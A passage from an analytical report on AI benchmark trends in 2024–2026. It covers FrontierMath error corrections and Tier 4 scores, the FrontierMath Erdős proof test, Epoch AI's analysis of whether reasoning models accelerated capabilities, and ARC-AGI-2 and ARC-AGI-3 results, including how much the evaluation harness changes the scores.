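| o3, high computation | 25.2% | 43% |

These adjustments are probably too large, because models can solve some flawed problems as intended. The 180 problems OpenAI used may also have had a different error rate. But the errors could not have created the jump in December, because they lowered all the scores by the same factor. This left the ratio between o3 and its predecessors unchanged and made the gap in percentage points look smaller than it was.

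The errors also made models look closer to their limits than they were. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that models had, between them, solved 57% of the problems. It estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70%, and that about 20% had no errors but were probably too hard for them. But only 58% of the problems were free of errors. The solved problems and the error-free problems need not be the same ones, but errors in the test may explain much of the models' apparent limit.

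The corrections would also allow a better check for leakage. A model that had learned from OpenAI's copy of the solutions would sometimes repeat their mistakes. If o3-preview gave the official but wrong answers to flawed problems, that would be hard to explain without leakage. Outsiders could check this only if OpenAI released the model's answers.

### Tier 4 from 5% to 97.6%

The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. henry recalls that Epoch AI once warned on its page of sample problems that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

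The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro raised this to 13%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected version. The corrections can explain only a small part of that rise. They affected 19 of the 50 problems, so by the same calculation as before, they would raise Gemini 3 Pro's 19% to at most about 31%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% for that model in September 2026. This corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems that remain in Tier 4, so the score appears to include some of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had originally kept from OpenAI. Even if all seven of the removed problems were among those 20, 13 would be left. Astra missed only one problem in total, so prior access to the answers cannot explain its score.

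With so few problems, comparisons between leading models are fragile. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that within about a day of the launch, OpenAI changed the Tier 4 score it listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra's own score stayed the same. Each problem is worth 2.4 points, so the first change amounts to four problems.

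Later that month, Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own. Every Tier 4 problem had now been solved at least once across all models' attempts, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Astra's 97.6% score, by contrast, came from a single set of results.

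### Problems nobody has solved

Every FrontierMath problem in Tiers 1–4 has an answer that its author already knew. In September 2026 Epoch AI introduced a test without known answers. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the test's 68 problems, all posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He looked for problems difficult and important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal.

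A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that this removes the need for an answer key. It also rules out the lucky or half-justified answers that can earn credit on FrontierMath. The problems are unsolved, so a model cannot have memorized their solutions. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

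GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247, taking about 15 hours on each. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, so money was not the main obstacle for the problems Astra solved. Most of the other problems remained unsolved after two to five attempts each.

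The gap between 97.6% and 3% is partly due to the change from known results to open questions, but the need to write proofs in Lean also widens it. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May 2026, its argument was 18 pages long. The later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to rebuild a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model could find a correct proof for one of the 68 problems and still run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

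## Was it a discontinuity? Combined indexes and the later ARC tests

The estimate that o3-preview's ARC-AGI-1 score came more than 50 years early depends on using the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o as the baseline and measuring progress in percentage points. Other reasonable choices give very different answers. The table below compares percentage points with log-odds, the ability scale used earlier, which is ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score p.

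| Gain | Earlier trend | Scale | Time needed at the earlier rate | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 75.7% | GPT-3 to GPT-4o | Percentage points | 57 years | 7 months |
| 5% to 75.7% | GPT-3 to GPT-4o | Log-odds | 4 to 10 years | 7 months |
| 35% to 75.7% | GPT-4o to o1 | Percentage points | 9 months | 15 days |
| 35% to 75.7% | GPT-4o to o1 | Log-odds | 5 months | 15 days |

The second row gives a range because a score of 0% has no finite log-odds. The range comes from assuming that GPT-3's true success rate was between 0.1% and 1%. Using Knoop's figure of 32% for o1 instead of 35% would add a month or two to the last two estimates.

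Only the first row meets AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and its estimate is long mostly because GPT-3 and GPT-4o were both on the flat bottom of the curve. Measured from o1, o3-preview was months early. That lead partly reflects OpenAI's release schedule, since the company had already previewed o1 in September.

### Epoch AI's search for a break

Measures that combine many tests are less exposed to the quirks of one curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability:

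- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale estimated from scores on many benchmarks;
- the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time;
- a mathematics index built from FrontierMath and several easier tests;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test.

Epoch fitted eight curves to the early part of each data set and used them to predict later scores. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. One option used two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Epoch then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data set. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each fit.

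The two-line version predicted best across the first three measures. In that version, reasoning models start with a one-off jump (a level shift) and then improve two to three times as fast as other models (a slope change).

The evidence is stronger for the faster rate than for the jump. Several smoothly accelerating curves, which have no jump, also predicted well on individual measures. Epoch also identified the reasoning models for the two-line version but not for the other curves. Epoch points out that the "reasoning model" label covers several changes that came within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and the long chain of thought.

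Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models have only five attempts to submit working code on this test and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that AI companies have not trained their models for such conditions. But the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break in the trend.

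The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming. Companies have deliberately worked on both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch therefore warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. ARC puzzles are neither mathematics nor programming, but a program can check the answers to them too, so a sharp rise on ARC-AGI-1 does not show that the acceleration extends to work that is hard to grade.

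### o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses an arbitrary scale on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. Using data from September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

| Model | Date in Epoch's data | ECI | 90% interval |
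|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| Released o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |

The released o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1. This was an ordinary gain for the period, since four months at 14 points a year would add 4.6. The two previous gains were larger. o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview, scored 6.6 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out less than three months earlier. Three months after o1-mini, o1 scored another 6.0 points higher.

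September 2024 appears to have been the larger step, but the intervals are too wide to prove it. o1-mini's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be from 3 to 8 points, and o3's lead over o1 could be from about 2 to 8, taking the extremes of both intervals.

o1-mini was also less of an outlier than it looks. Epoch calculated a range in which the next record-setting non-reasoning model should fall 90% of the time. In mid-September 2024 that range reached up to 137.8, so o1-mini's 136.6 was still inside it. o1 was the first model to clear the range, which by then ended at about 139. Measured against the old trend line, o1-mini was about 8 months early, o1 about 16 months and the released o3 about 20. None of them comes near ten years.

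The index does not include o3-preview, so it cannot be used to measure the size of the December result directly. If o3-preview was roughly as capable as the released o3, it would have scored 147.1 on 20 December 2024, when the trend for reasoning models was at 141.1 and the top of the 90% range was 144.3. That would have made it an outlier, about five months ahead of the trend. But the comparison is unfair, because Epoch dates models by release and OpenAI announced o3 four months before releasing it. The two versions also performed very differently on ARC-AGI-1, so they may not have been equally capable.

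### Objections to the trend lines

Another analysis by Epoch AI, using data up to the end of 2025, dated the acceleration differently. It found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. If the ECI did speed up in April, reasoning models cannot have started that acceleration.

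The early date may come from fitting a bend to scores that actually jumped. A line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the higher scores that follow. For example, on 12 September 2024 Epoch's current trend line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above its other trend line. The reasoning line is also steeper, so if it is extended backwards, the two cross in about February 2024. A bend in April is therefore compatible with a jump in September, but equally compatible with a gradual acceleration that began before reasoning models. There were too few record-setting models in 2024 to rule out the gradual acceleration.

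The other objection is that nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 136 on the ECI represents as much ability as the step from 144 to 150. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another would keep every model in the same order, but could turn an acceleration into steady progress. METR's time horizon has the same problem. Steady doubling is a straight line on the logarithmic scale Epoch uses for its analysis, but would look like an acceleration in plain hours.

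Comparisons in calendar time avoid this problem because they use only the order of the models. No non-reasoning model in Epoch's data passed o1-mini for five and a half months, until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 was still 5 points below o1, although OpenAI released it ten weeks after Epoch's date for o1. Reasoning models therefore led other models of the same period on any scale that keeps the order. A lead of five and a half months is a modest jump by historical standards, and its length is uncertain because the intervals for o1-mini and GPT-4.5 overlap.

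### The records of September and November 2026

Epoch fitted its trend for reasoning models to releases up to June 2026, so later models provide a fresh test.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September, when the trend was at about 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave the model's score as 166, almost exactly on the trend. By November, Epoch AI gave its score as 169, above the trend but within the range.

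Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November. The trend for that day was about 168 and the range ended at 173.9, so the score was right at the edge. The trend would not have reached 174 until April 2027, about five months later, which is the same lead calculated above for a hypothetical o3-preview.

Epoch noted that Fable 5.2 was above trend but called its score "just one data point". Epoch had also just changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of stronger models by about a point on average, enough to determine which side of the boundary Fable 5.2 falls on. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. The second model adds some support, but two models from the same month cannot show whether the rate of progress has changed again.

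An index also hides differences between skills. Lee scored GPT-6 Astra at 170 on mathematics benchmarks, a record, but at 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Hong tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### ARC-AGI-2: the same rise a year later

If the shape of the scoring curve explains much of the jump on ARC-AGI-1, similar jumps should appear on other tests when models reach the steep part of those tests' curves. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of puzzles in the same grid format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a human study showing that people can solve all the ARC-AGI-2 tasks without training.

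Chollet had expected o3-preview to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. In April 2025 the released o3, which used less compute than o3-preview, scored under 3%, which fits his forecast. It had scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1. The difference between its two scores is at least 3.6 in log-odds, about twice the step from o1 to o3-preview. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 did not jump when OpenAI released o3.

The rise came later. Scores on the test rose by more than 80 percentage points over twelve months, reaching 85% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Over the same period the ECI, which combines many tests, rose 12 points counting GPT-5.5, or 15 counting the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro. Either is roughly a normal year's gain.

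Scores rose similarly in ARC Prize's yearly competition, where entrants had no access to commercial models during the test. In 2025, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, at $0.20 per task. In the 2026 results, released on 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%, and *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

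In the 2026 contest, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Leading language models are thousands of times larger. Specialized methods can evidently reach this score without broad ability, so part of the commercial models' rise could also come from skill at this kind of puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-3: a steep rise and a harness worth 36 points

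In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan how to win. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of the games.

That spring, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra with different harnesses.

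Over the many moves of a game, the harness sends the model a series of separate requests. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it keeps. Any reasoning not in those notes is lost, and the model may have to work out the same rule again. The Provider Adapter harness instead preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, the harness uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version.

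| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard: score and total cost | Provider Adapter: score and total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At maximum effort, the adapter adds 36 points and cuts the cost by a third. Cost also falls as effort rises, whereas it rose with effort for o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1. A model that reasons more about each move finishes the game in fewer moves, so it needs fewer requests. With the adapter, effort barely affects the score, because the score is already close to the maximum.

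OpenAI had argued for this kind of setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compact its history.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it tests them all under the same conditions. The adapter is a better guide to what customers can achieve with the product, since developers can turn these settings on. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Astra "saturates" the test at 99.9%. That is true with the adapter, but Astra scored less than two-thirds of the maximum under the standard harness.

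Even with the standard harness, Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 was larger than o3-preview's on ARC-AGI-1, though it took longer. The rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is 3.0 in log-odds over about two months, compared with 1.8 over 15 days from o1 to o3-preview. (This assumes the official harness did not change in between.) On the ECI, Lee's figures put Astra only 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 4.4 between o1 and the released o3. Epoch's later figure of 169 would make the gain larger, but either way the rise was far more abrupt on ARC-AGI-3 than on the ECI.

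The harness still mattered at the end of the year. Faisal reports these scores:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 20 points under one harness and by 2.5 under the other, so saying that one model is far ahead of another on this test means little without naming the harness. Better memory also helped outside the big companies. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place among the competition's papers with a method that keeps a complete record of what the model has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-3, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

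### How ARC Prize reads the run of results

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems a technology "on par with the invention of LLMs" and credited ARC-AGI with pinpointing their arrival in 2024. The ECI supports the view that reasoning models brought a lasting change, but puts their arrival in September 2024. ARC-AGI-1 showed little sign of the change then, as o1-preview scored only 4 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the semi-private set.

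According to Faisal's summary of ARC Prize's view of 2026, leading models can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. ARC Prize considers goal-setting, planning, memory and exploration the skills behind both the year's mathematical proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 scores. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. Such tasks may be hard for most people too, which would depart from Chollet's 2024 standard of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.
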